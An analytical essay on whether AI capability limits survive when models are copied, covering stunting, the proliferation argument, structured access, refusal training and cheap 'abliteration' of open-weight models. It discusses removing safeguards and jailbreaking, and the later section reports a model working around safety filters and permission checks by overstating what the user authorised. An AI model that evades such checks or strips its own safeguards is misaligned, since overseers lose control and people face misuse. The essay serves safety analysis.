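# Whether safety limits on an AI's capabilities survive copying

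## What it means to limit an AI, and what can be copied

A capability limit is a restriction that a developer places on what an AI system can do, to make it safer. Suppose a developer builds a general AI, able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and fears that it could outgrow human control. The developer caps its memory so that it can store and recall no more than a person could, and finds it manageable with the cap. The developer then gives the design to other groups, who have their own computers and their own reasons for wanting a stronger system. They don't have to keep the cap. The proliferation argument is the claim that a limit fails as protection because someone will copy the design and run it without the limit. The strength of the argument depends on what the limit consists of and exactly what the other groups receive.

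### Limiting an AI and shaping what it wants

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways of controlling a very capable AI. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them as capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. An AI that has learned to care about human welfare keeps all its abilities, so its makers rely on its goals. An AI without internet access, or without any knowledge of chemistry, can do less whatever its goals are, so developers can limit it even if they cannot tell what it wants.

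Bostrom calls reducing an AI's faculties or its information "stunting". He listed it with other forms of capability control, such as boxing (cutting the AI's contact with the outside world) and tripwires (tests that trigger a shutdown). He worried that the right amount of stunting may be hard to find, since an AI weak enough to be safe may be useless, and one strong enough to be useful may still be dangerous. Withholding information may also fail to limit a strong AI, because it may infer a great deal from very little.

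The guide notes that stunting may at best delay a superintelligence, until somebody less careful builds an unconstrained AI that overtakes the controlled one. Stunting would then be like slowing AI research, which helps for a while but doesn't solve the problem by itself. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a limited AI might be almost as useful as an unlimited one, or might help people reach a more stable situation.

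Some current safeguards fall between Bostrom's two categories. Refusal training, for example, makes a model decline certain requests, which works as a capability limit for the user. But the model keeps the underlying knowledge and ability, and this matters a good deal once someone else has a copy.

### Artificial stupidity

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, turned the general idea of stunting into a list of specifications. They wanted to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human intelligence, at or below the level of an average person. The term "artificial stupidity" comes from chatbots and games. In Alan Turing's test of 1950, a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. A machine that answers every sum instantly and correctly is easy to identify, so programmers add typing errors.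 Video game designers make computer-controlled opponents miss their first shot. Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed the same kind of handicap as a safety measure.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy began with storage. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with some five thousand synapses each, which makes 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> connections. At one bit per connection, it could hold at most around 10<sup>15</sup> bits. They put the price of that much disk space at about $50,000 in 2017. (They seem to have multiplied a price per gigabyte by a number of gigabits; the result should be nearer $6,000.) At either price, storage on the scale of a brain is cheap, so only a deliberate cap would keep an AGI below it. They recommended a cap far below the brain's capacity and called anything over 10 Gb unsafe. The compressed text of the English Wikipedia took up about 12 Gb, and in their view an AGI with a permanent copy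 would have direct access to all human knowledge.

They based their limits on memory access on a model of human mental computation with two tapes, a long one for long-term memory and a very short one for working memory. The short tape would hold two or three pointers to items on the long one, and the AGI would have to retrieve data more slowly than a person does, though they admitted that nobody has a clear estimate of the human rate. They also suggested adding artificial delays to processing. A person needs up to 100 milliseconds to take in a complex image, and the time needed to make a choice grows linearly with the entropy (uncertainty) of the alternatives. An AGI built to the same rule would take a fixed extra time whenever the number of equally likely options doubled.

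Trazzi and Yampolskiy found processing speed harder to limit. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at some two billion cycles a second. But the brain does far more in parallel, so a conventional chip slowed to the brain's rate might not manage general intelligence in real time. They also considered capping operations per second. Bostrom had estimated that the brain performs at most 10<sup>17</sup>, but evolution did not necessarily make those operations efficient, so an AGI under the same cap might get more out of each one. They concluded that limiting the number of operations is not enough on its own.

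None of these caps would hold if the AGI could rewrite itself or buy computing power online. The proposal therefore bans self-modification, either through a hard-coded rule or by encrypting the source code. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argued that a machine of at most human intelligence would lack the manipulation skills to talk a human into lifting the ban. This argument is weak, since ordinary people persuade one another to break rules all the time.

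Trazzi and Yampolskiy's last measure was to build in human biases, and they listed fourteen. The planning fallacy, a human tendency to plan badly, would spoil any attempt at a takeover. Status quo bias would make inaction attractive. The spotlight effect would make the AGI overestimate how many people were watching it, so it would behave the same with and without supervision. They tested none of this, and they warned that biases can also lead to irrational behaviour. Several of the biases do not limit ability. Mere exposure to people, for instance, is supposed to give the AGI good intentions towards them, which is a form of motivation selection.

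The paper's conclusion lists several limitations. The design assumes that the first AGI will come from emulating the brain with neural networks. Preventing self-improvement might be very difficult, and might be incompatible with corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it. A machine under such heavy constraints may be unable to show general intelligence, which is a stronger form of Bostrom's worry about usefulness. The design also offers no route to a safe superintelligence. The conclusion does not list copying as a limitation, though a reader on an online forum raised it as an objection. *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), a shorter journal version, kept the hardware caps, left out the list of biases and repeated that hardware limits are insufficient without software limits.

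### Abilities that come together

Setting each faculty at its own human level assumes that a designer can adjust one without the others. Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt this in *Limited AGI*, a short reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum last updated in 2017. He argued that particular abilities often derive from a general architecture. An AGI has no separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes, so nobody can build the two abilities at different levels. To know which limits are easy, a designer needs a good picture of the processes inside the system and where they naturally divide. Yudkowsky still saw a use for limits. An AI that only has to carry out tasks of limited scope may need only limited powers, and he preferred a system that never runs a dangerous search to one that runs it and has to get the right answer. But he added that more power is useful for almost any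 goal, so an AI would tend to seek it in many places, and its designers would have to block the tendency in each.

In the comments under *Superintelligence 13*, one commenter described an AI with a list of taboo subjects, including structured programming languages, and a separate program that would censor its inputs and erase forbidden thoughts. Another replied that understanding structure is probably integral to general intelligence, and that an AI barred from its own code might still build a stronger intelligence in its memory. This objection seems weaker for facts than for skills. Reasoning about cars plausibly uses the same abilities as reasoning about planes, but the details of a particular laboratory protocol may appear in relatively few documents, which a developer can leave out of the training data.

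Researchers still aim to limit AIs on purpose. Scientists from AI companies, government institutes and universities met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. Their agenda describes an AI's power as a combination of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at a task). A system with all three is the hardest to control, so it may be enough to limit one of them. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very intelligent in one narrow field but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. Even a car that drove itself better than any human would pose a negligible risk of escaping control, because it could only drive.

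Each property has its own kind of limit. Sandboxing restricts autonomy by confining a system so that it can affect little outside a closed environment. Unlearning restricts generality by altering a trained model so that it loses a particular body of knowledge or skill. Intelligence can be limited by using a system no more intelligent than the job requires. Sorting limits this way partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, since a sandbox works without anyone having to find separable parts inside the model. The Singapore agenda acknowledges that the methods are not always reliable, or competitive in practical use.

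Bostrom's fear that a safe machine would be useless also seems to apply to some uses more than others. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) separate how capable a system may become from who may obtain it, and propose three tiers of access. The lowest tier, for education, consists of systems with deliberately limited capabilities. They argue that a small model provides most of the teaching value with a fraction of the potential for misuse, and they would let anyone download it. A small model would not be enough for the highest tier, which covers defence and critical infrastructure, and there they rely on controlling access.

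### Weights, training and compute

Whether a limit survives copying depends on how developers make AI systems. Most current systems use neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeated correction, in which the model processes examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance when it makes mistakes. The model's knowledge exists only in the weights, not in written rules, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it. Here, a holder is anyone who has a copy, whether by release, purchase or theft. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer lets anyone download.

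Training happens in stages that differ greatly in cost. In pre-training, the model acquires its broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The computing power used to train or run a model is called compute and is measured in arithmetic operations or chip-hours. Developing a leading system from scratch, including compute, data and skilled staff, now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples and takes far fewer resources. Developers use it to make a model good at a task or to teach it to refuse requests, but someone who holds a copy of the model can use it to teach the model something else.

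A model is only one part of the system a customer uses. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, content processing and access to the web. Developers also add filters that block harmful questions or answers, and a copy of the model does not include them.

These facts make Trazzi and Yampolskiy's storage cap look dated. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with roughly 120 billion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, the file is about 60 gigabytes. That exceeds the cap before the model stores any documents, and the file already contains what the model learned in training.

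### Kinds of copy and places for a limit

"Copying an AI" can mean taking its weights, code, method, or outputs. The weights are the most complete copy, because they give the holder a working model at once. Code means the programs that train or run a model, and training code produces nothing until someone supplies data and pays for the compute. A method is knowledge of how to build the system, which can spread through papers or through staff who change employers, even if the groups share no files. Outputs are the answers a model gives. Another developer can train a second model on them so that it acquires the first one's abilities, a technique known as distillation. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so it can be used on closed models too.

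Developers release different combinations of these things. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta's Llama models come with weights and the code for running them but not the training code, while the BigScience project released the weights, data and code for its model BLOOM under a licence that restricts their use. The opening example is closest to a copy of the method or the code, but most of the current dispute is about weights.

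The limit can sit in four places. The first is the service around the model, which may have filters, account bans or a sandbox. Toh and Jain list what a developer can do while hosting a model: monitor its use, restrict the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. Letting people use a model under such controls, without giving them its weights, is called structured access. The second place is the model's trained behaviour, such as refusals. The third is its knowledge, which a developer can limit through unlearning or data filtering. Data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns it. The fourth is the hardware, where memory or speed can be capped.

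The table crosses the two divisions. Each cell answers the question whether a limit in that place travels with that kind of copy.

| Where the limit sits | Weights | Code | Method | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service around the model | No. The holder runs the model without the service. | Only if the code includes the service, and the copier can delete that part. | No, unless the copier chooses to build one. | In part. Blocked answers never reach the copier. |
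| Trained behaviour | Yes, until the holder trains it away. | Only as a training step, which the copier can skip. | Only as advice, which the copier can ignore. | In part. The copier can discard refusals but lacks the answers behind them. |
| Knowledge | Yes, until the holder teaches the subject again. | No. The copier chooses the training data. | No. The copier chooses the training data. | Yes. A model cannot pass on what it does not know. |
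| Hardware | No. The file runs on any sufficiently large machine. | Only as a setting, which the copier can change. | No. The copier chooses the machine. | No. A slow machine only delivers its answers more slowly. |

The two cells marked "yes, until" can differ widely in practice. Tamper resistance is the amount of work a holder must do to remove a limit from the weights, measured in training steps, data or money. A limit that costs a few dollars to remove is copied with the file but offers little protection. The bottom row describes a cap on the developer's own machine, but governments that control the supply of chips can also limit other people's machines. In the columns for code and method, a copier who escapes the limit still has to pay for a new training run, which most groups can't afford for a leading system.

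Whether the memory cap in the opening example survives copying depends on how the developer builds it. If the cap is set by the machine's memory, it doesn't apply to a copy run on another machine. If the developer meets the cap by training a model with few weights, the limit is in the file, and every copy is as small as the original. A group that wants a larger model must then train one with its own data and compute.

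## The argument that someone will copy the design and drop the limit

The proliferation argument appears in forum comments, a chat transcript and short passages of longer works, and it seems to have no founding paper. Its versions differ in their assumptions about who copies what.

### How the argument developed

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of safety proposals, observed that AGIs might be expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so they could spread quickly once somebody had built one. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation would need global cooperation, because one nation that refused to take part might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They also reported the economist James Miller's point that the more developers there are, the more risks each will take, since each reasons that somebody else might take the risk first.

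In 2018 a reader on an online forum applied similar reasoning to the memory and speed caps that Trazzi and Yampolskiy had proposed, objecting that the caps would work only if everyone adopted them and that everyone had a selfish reason to make their own AI slightly smarter than the competition's. One of the authors replied that they saw the caps as a way to contain an AI during safety testing, and that laboratories skipping the tests to get a powerful system quickly was a separate problem. A reader also suggested that a slightly subhuman AI might help people build a safe self-improving one, and the author agreed that such AIs could help to design safer ones. The exchange is about laboratories that each build their own AI and decide whether to cap it, rather than laboratories that copy a capped design.

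Copying plays a larger part in Yudkowsky's version, which appears in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat from September 2021. Yudkowsky expected the AI company DeepMind to build AGI first. If China, France or someone else did not immediately steal the code and run it again "with higher bounds on the for loops", he expected another group to build it in about a year. A for loop repeats a step a set number of times. That number is the limit here, and anyone with the code could raise it to make the program compute for longer. Yudkowsky could imagine Anthropic, another AI company, also declining to turn its system up, but thought that after two years the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal from one another.

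In another of his examples, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each steal a copy. China and Russia decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies, and everybody dies. He wrote that even if three groups keep the system below a lethal level, "the 4th party will go for it". He assumed that the system becomes more capable simply by getting more computing resources, and that for a long time nobody can align it (give it goals compatible with human survival) well enough to increase its capability safely.

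Yudkowsky did not conclude that holding back is pointless. He thought that at least some leaders of the top companies would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and his pessimism was about what would happen once the technology had spread further. Even in that case, he preferred a world that ends a year later to one that ends immediately.

*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's later list of reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone, contains a version of the argument that needs no theft. He argued that building a very weak system doesn't solve the problem, because more actors will later be able to build a stronger one, and one of them will. A sponge is very safe, he wrote, but building one does not prevent Facebook's laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He expected that two years after the first actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.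 He thought that restraint by all the powerful actors would only delay the danger, unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. He therefore thought that the leading developer would have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent others from building a dangerous one, and that no AI weak enough to be safe could do this.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, proposed a field of research called "reimplementation security" to prevent people from modifying or rebuilding AI systems in unsafe ways. They compare the problem to that of an employee who can make large payments from his employer's bank account. One hopes that an outsider couldn't get him to abuse this power by giving him a drug that distorts his sense of right and wrong.

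Critch and Krueger suggested that if someone could modify a system or scale it up until it threatened the public, the developer should probably obfuscate the code (make it hard to understand) before sharing it. They also suggested that large teams working on a system close to escaping human control could make changes without access to the full source code, and that someone should monitor, and often restrict, access to hardware powerful enough to reverse-engineer such a system. They warned that an AI that resisted correction could use the same obfuscation techniques to stop humans from repairing it. Obfuscation also seems less useful for neural networks than for ordinary programs, because someone who has the weights can fine-tune them without understanding them.

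*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that safety features lose much of their value if the developer shares the system in a way that lets others get around them. It distinguishes use controls, which govern who may use a system and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering the system or building their own version. Use controls depend on the second kind to protect them. If a developer publishes the weights, code and training data, a user can retrain the model to learn an ability the developer deliberately left out, or repeat the original training with different data and no penalty for unsafe behaviour.

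Shevlane argued that withholding selected pieces of information does not solve the problem, because no amount of information lets people achieve only the beneficial ends. Microsoft researchers withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text when they published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, but users could find substitutes online. A developer also can't take information back after sharing it, or be sure that recipients won't pass it on. Shevlane therefore preferred structured access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers.

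*Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the argument most bluntly. It predicts that unrestricted copies of any powerful AI will appear soon after its release, because someone with the skill to remove its restrictions will want it to do things it currently won't. The copies might start with a deliberate release, a leak, a theft, or an AI that sends out its own weights. Users made "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama models shortly after each release, and the commentary explains that the training process that instils restrictions can also remove them. This is good evidence about refusal training, but it has little bearing on a model that never learned the dangerous subject.

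### The premises

Together, these versions make an argument with five premises:

1. The limit can be separated from the rest of the system.
2. Others obtain the design or rebuild it.
3. Removing the limit costs much less than building an equally capable system anew.
4. At least one holder wants to remove the limit.
5. Nobody stops that holder, or contains the harm, in time.

If all five premises are true, the limit fails as protection. All five are empirical, and whether they hold can differ from one limit to the next. Engineers can test whether a limit can be removed from a particular model and what removing it costs. The other premises are largely forecasts about people, companies and governments.

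Premise 1 is true of Yudkowsky's loop bound but false of a model trained with few weights, which has no larger model inside it. The premise is also plausible for many narrow limits. Yudkowsky doubted that designers can separate abilities, and in *AGI Ruin* he gave the example that any system able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. If he is right, a developer who forbids a system from driving blue cars restricts that ability without removing it.

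A developer could make the premise false by tying the limit to the system's performance, so that removing the limit ruins the performance. Shevlane described an early attempt called MimosaNet, which adds weights that don't affect the model's performance until someone modifies them, and then change it dramatically. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) still lists models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes among the things researchers need to create. It also lists models that run only on particular hardware, which would make leaked weights hard to use.

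*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists three ways others can get a system: open release, theft, and reproduction, which means producing another model that performs at least as well. Premise 2 is false only if the developer and its competitors close off all three. A single theft may be enough, since a thief can copy stolen weights across the internet. *Artificial Influence* (2023) contrasts this with centrifuges and uranium ore, which a thief can't copy. The number of holders could therefore jump from one to thousands, rather than growing gradually as in Yudkowsky's story.

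The cost of removing a limit (premise 3) matters because it determines how many holders of the model can remove it. Using a finished model is vastly cheaper than creating one, as *Frontier AI Regulation* noted, so many more people can misuse a leading model than could build it. But a model that is cheap to use may still have limits that are expensive to remove. Refusals are cheap to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the resources needed as minimal, and AI Frontiers gives a figure of about $200 for Llama 2. Premise 3 would be false for a limit that took nearly a full training run to undo. Cheap removal also doesn't help a group that rebuilds the system from its method, because that group has to pay for the training anyway.

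One participant in the 2021 discussion questioned premise 4, suggesting that perhaps nobody wants an unaligned AGI. In the participant's view, people want the benefits of automated intelligence and don't foresee the consequences, so a careful developer could remove the danger by supplying those benefits. Yudkowsky answered that many developers would eagerly build an unaligned AGI, because they think it would be exciting or profitable and don't expect it to destroy the world. The two agree that hardly anyone wants the disaster, but they disagree about whether people will recognise the danger in time.

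Further motives include indifference to human survival, malice and moral confusion (Critch and Krueger), economic and geopolitical competition (Shevlane), and fun (AI Frontiers). A limit could also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Critch and Krueger describe a case where group A deploys an AI that lacks one key ability, group B publishes an algorithm, and group A's AI learns about the algorithm and uses it to acquire the ability. This would remove a limit if group A had left the ability out for safety.

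Premise 5 is about what happens after the limit is gone. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) accepts much of the argument before it. The paper expects decisions about safeguards to vary more as the number of developers grows, and some countries to stay permissive even if others make safeguards compulsory. It concludes that societies will also have to adapt so that misuse does less damage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends combining export controls, information security and safeguards in AI systems instead of relying on a perfect guarantee. It also recommends stronger infrastructure and stocks of protective equipment in case misuse happens anyway.

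Such measures might contain the harm from a chatbot that helps a criminal, but they would do much less against the AGI that Yudkowsky describes. AI Frontiers also doubts that defenders would benefit as much as attackers from a widely available AGI, because the United States and its allies already have excellent physicists and virologists, and terrorists mostly don't.

### The number of holders

The chance that premise 4 is true depends on how many holders there are. Suppose each of *n* holders removes the limit with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so at least one removes it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

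| Chance that a given holder removes the limit | 3 holders | 20 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 3% | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 63% |

These values of *p* are only illustrations. With many holders, the overall risk can be high even if each holder is very reliable. To keep it below 10% with 1,000 holders, each holder's chance of removing the limit would have to be less than about 1 in 9,500.

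When there are few holders, the outcome depends heavily on *p*. If each of Yudkowsky's four parties has a 16% chance of turning the system up, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Raising that to 95% requires a 53% chance for each party. His confident prediction therefore assumes either that the parties are rather reckless or that there are many more than four.

Real holders also differ in how likely they are to remove the limit. If one holder out of 20 is certain to remove it and the other 19 never will, the average probability is still 5%, but the chance that someone removes it is 100% instead of 64%. For any given average, the chance that at least one independent holder removes the limit is lowest when all are equally likely to do so.

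Holders probably don't decide independently, because they live under the same laws, read the same research and watch what the others do. Suppose there is a 90% chance that something restrains all of them, such as an effective law, and that if it fails, each holder independently has a 50% chance of removing the limit. A given holder's overall chance of removing it is still 5%, but the chance that at least one does is about 9% for 3 holders and 10% for 20 or 1,000. If all holders always made the same choice, a thousand would be no more likely than one to produce an unrestricted copy. But the restraint has to cover nearly everyone, because 14 independent holders whom the law doesn't cover, each with a 5% chance of removing the limit, are enough to make removal more likely than not.

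The calculation treats a single removal as failure, which is right if one unrestricted copy can cause a catastrophe. For smaller harms, such as spam, the number of unrestricted copies matters more, and it averages *np*. If 1,000 holders each have a 5% chance of removing the limit, at least one almost certainly will, but about 950 will leave it in place. The other 50 are probably the most inclined to misuse the system, so the limit prevents less than 95% of the harm.

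### Holders who mean well

Even if every holder cares only about the common good, *p* may not be small. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers *N* agents, each of whom could take an action that affects everyone. Each agent estimates the action's true value *V* with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, an agent mistakes it for a good one with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), where *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the errors. The chance that at least one agent acts on this mistake is again 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

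Bostrom and colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic agent determines what happens, even if the agents are not too optimistic on average. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the action is harmful by one standard deviation. Each agent then has a 16% chance of misjudging it, so four well-meaning agents could be enough for about a 50% chance that someone acts and causes the outcome Yudkowsky feared. If the harm is three standard deviations, only about one agent in 740 misjudges it, but with 1,000 agents there is still a 74% chance that at least one will.

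One of the historical examples Bostrom and colleagues give is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. The staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than disclosure, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues left open whether this made the world worse, but the case shows that people outside the group that first held a design can rebuild it and judge differently whether to release it.

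They proposed that agents in this position should be less willing to act alone. An agent can consider what the action would be worth if everyone else's estimate were lower than its own. In one version of their model, each of four agents should act only if it estimates the value at more than one standard deviation. Agents can also defer to a vote or a shared rule. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until a conference produced guidelines the following year. Agreements like this lead agents to hold back together.

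But they only bind people who care about the common good and are willing to defer to others. National laws may also shift the problem from individuals to nations, because the nation that views an action most favourably is the one most likely to allow it. The curse is milder if people can undo a mistake, but they usually can't once someone has published an unrestricted copy.

### What the argument does and does not apply to

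None of the five premises depends on the safeguard being a capability limit. If a developer trains an AI to care about human welfare and someone steals the weights, the thief can train it to care about something else. The drug in Critch and Krueger's analogy likewise changes Bob's judgement but leaves his access to the bank account intact. Good values may even be easier to remove than some limits, because whoever has the weights only needs to retrain the model's behaviour, not supply missing knowledge or a larger model.

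A critic who rejects capability limits because someone will copy the design without them therefore can't simply recommend giving AIs good values instead. The critic could answer that a fully capable AI with good values might help to stop everyone else, which a deliberately weak one could not. This is Yudkowsky's point about the sponge, and it identifies a disadvantage of capability limits that good values don't share. But someone would have to align a very powerful system before others catch up. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky thought this was too hard to do in the three months to two years that the leading developer might have.

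Copying also does not defeat a limit meant only to protect the developer's own tests, which was the purpose given in the 2018 reply. When a laboratory tests an AI on its own machines, a memory cap only has to hold there until the tests end. If someone later steals the design and runs it without the cap, the cap will still have made the laboratory's tests safer. A different weakness of capped tests is that an AI that behaves well under the cap may behave differently when its own developer lifts it, because, as Yudkowsky warned in *AGI Ruin*, problems at high levels of intelligence may not show up at lower ones, or may return after a first fix.

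## Limits added to a model that keeps the ability

The proliferation argument assumes that removing a limit costs much less than building an equally capable system. This assumption is easiest to check for a model that already has the ability its developer wants to restrict. A company that runs such a model for customers can filter their requests and the model's answers, cap how long the model works on a task, or train it to refuse. The model keeps what it has learned in all three cases. Only refusal training changes the weights, so someone who copies the weights gets the refusals but not the filters, and usually not the caps.

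### One model at two levels of restriction

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only people and organisations vetted by Anthropic can access directly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its pre-release tests, confirms that the two have identical weights. Whatever makes Fable 5.1 more restricted must therefore be outside the weights. Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, reports that Anthropic described the safeguards on the previous pair, released in June, as a layer of configuration applied when the model runs.

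The filter against cyberattacks has two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) and passes on anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate AI model then examines those conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block them. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its own automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because these make widespread abuse possible. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers blocked requests.

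The filter greatly limits what a customer can do. In one test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to turn known crashes in an older version of the Firefox browser into working attacks. With the safeguards off, it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so the model would probably do worse against a real browser. Anthropic published no result for Fable 5.1, because the filter fired consistently in all its cybersecurity tests and Fable performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. A customer of Fable 5.1 therefore gets roughly the hacking ability of an older model, but a thief with the weights would get the ability of Mythos 5.1.

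The restrictions may also reduce performance on ordinary work. TechSpot reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding. Since the two models have the same weights, the gap is most likely due to the filters sometimes blocking harmless steps. Both scores come from Anthropic, as do the Firefox results.

Such filters seem fairly strong against customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the announcement of the June models, describes a programme that rewarded outsiders for finding flaws. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user work with the model as if its safeguards weren't there. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely,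 so it wants to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them on a large scale. It keeps records of all traffic for 30 days for this purpose.

These defences work only when Anthropic runs the model. A jailbreaker has to get past the filter, often repeatedly and at the risk of losing the account, but someone with a stolen copy can run it without the filter. The 1,000 hours of testing are therefore evidence only of how well the defences work against customers.

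A developer that runs the model itself can also change the limits after release. Fable 5.1 has a looser limit than Fable 5 and lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. In June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the US government had issued an export control directive against them. A government can order a company to stop offering a service, but the order would not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

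A limit outside the weights can also fail without any copying if the model works around it, so a filter has to withstand the model as well as its users. Anthropic found cases in its internal use where Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. It sometimes did this by overstating what the user had authorised. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

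### Caps on running time and context

A developer can limit how long a model works or how much text it can consider at once (its context length). These limits are normally settings in the program that runs the model. For example, a service might stop an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) after a fixed number of steps. Someone who has a copy of the model can choose a larger number, as with the loop bound in Yudkowsky's example.

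Anthropic used a cap of this kind when it tested Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Each attempt could last at most 300 turns, but the model sometimes stopped earlier. In a second set of attempts, the test program prompted it to continue whenever this happened, and the average number of milestones it reached, out of 16, rose from 11.80 to 12.61. Whoever runs a model can therefore override its tendency to stop early, though the gain here was modest. A much tighter cap on turns would presumably have reduced the score more than early stopping did, but only for people who could not change the cap.

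Context length can be partly a property of the weights. A model trained only on short texts usually handles much longer ones badly, and a copy has the same weakness. But a model can compensate for a short context if it can save notes to a file and read them later. When Anthropic gave Fable 5 such a file while it played *Slay the Spire*, a card game, its performance improved three times as much as Opus 4.8's did with the same help. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that a cap on context may restrict a more capable model less, because that model makes better use of notes.

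### Refusal training

Refusal training, unlike a filter, changes the model's weights. The developer fine-tunes the model on requests and preferred responses, including refusals of dangerous requests, until it tends to refuse similar requests by itself. This requires the model to keep some of the restricted knowledge, since recognising that a question is about making a bomb requires some knowledge of explosives.

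*Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, draws the same distinction. A model's capability limits how much help it could give, while its guardrails and disposition determine how much of that help it does give. The commentary calls guardrails "probably removable for all open-weight models". If so, the first premise of the proliferation argument would be true of refusals in general, because someone with a copy of the model could remove the refusals and keep the capability.

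There is some evidence about why a model's refusals can be removed so easily while its abilities remain. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a 2024 paper by the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues, who found that a small part of a model could determine whether it refused a request, and that models refused much less often without it. If refusal depended on the same parts of the model as its knowledge of chemistry or programming, removing refusal would probably damage that knowledge too.

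Removing the refusals from Llama 2, a 2023 model, cost about $200, according to the AI Frontiers commentary. Today's models can be much larger, so removal may cost more. But even at a hundred times that price, it would cost about $20,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading system. A $20,000 price might deter a curious individual, but hardly a company, a criminal group or an intelligence service.

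Once one holder of the model removes the refusals and publishes the result, everyone else can download it without knowing how to make the change themselves. The difficulty of removing the refusals therefore determines how soon the first unrestricted copy appears, but has little effect on how many people can use it afterwards.

A closed model has refusals in its weights too. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so when Anthropic describes it in one place as having no safeguards, it seems to mean no filters. A thief would have to remove those refusals from the final weights, but Anthropic also mentions a "helpful-only" version, which exists during training and has no safeguards to remove. A developer that keeps an unrestricted version for testing has to guard it at least as carefully as the one it sells.

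### Unrestricted models, free and for sale

Removing safeguards from AI models has become common. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, hosted more than 6,500 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that someone has taken out the safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. This figure counts listings, some of which may be modified versions of the same original model, and it doesn't measure how well the modified models work or how many people use them. But it is easily enough to show that at least one holder of a popular open-weight model will remove its refusals.

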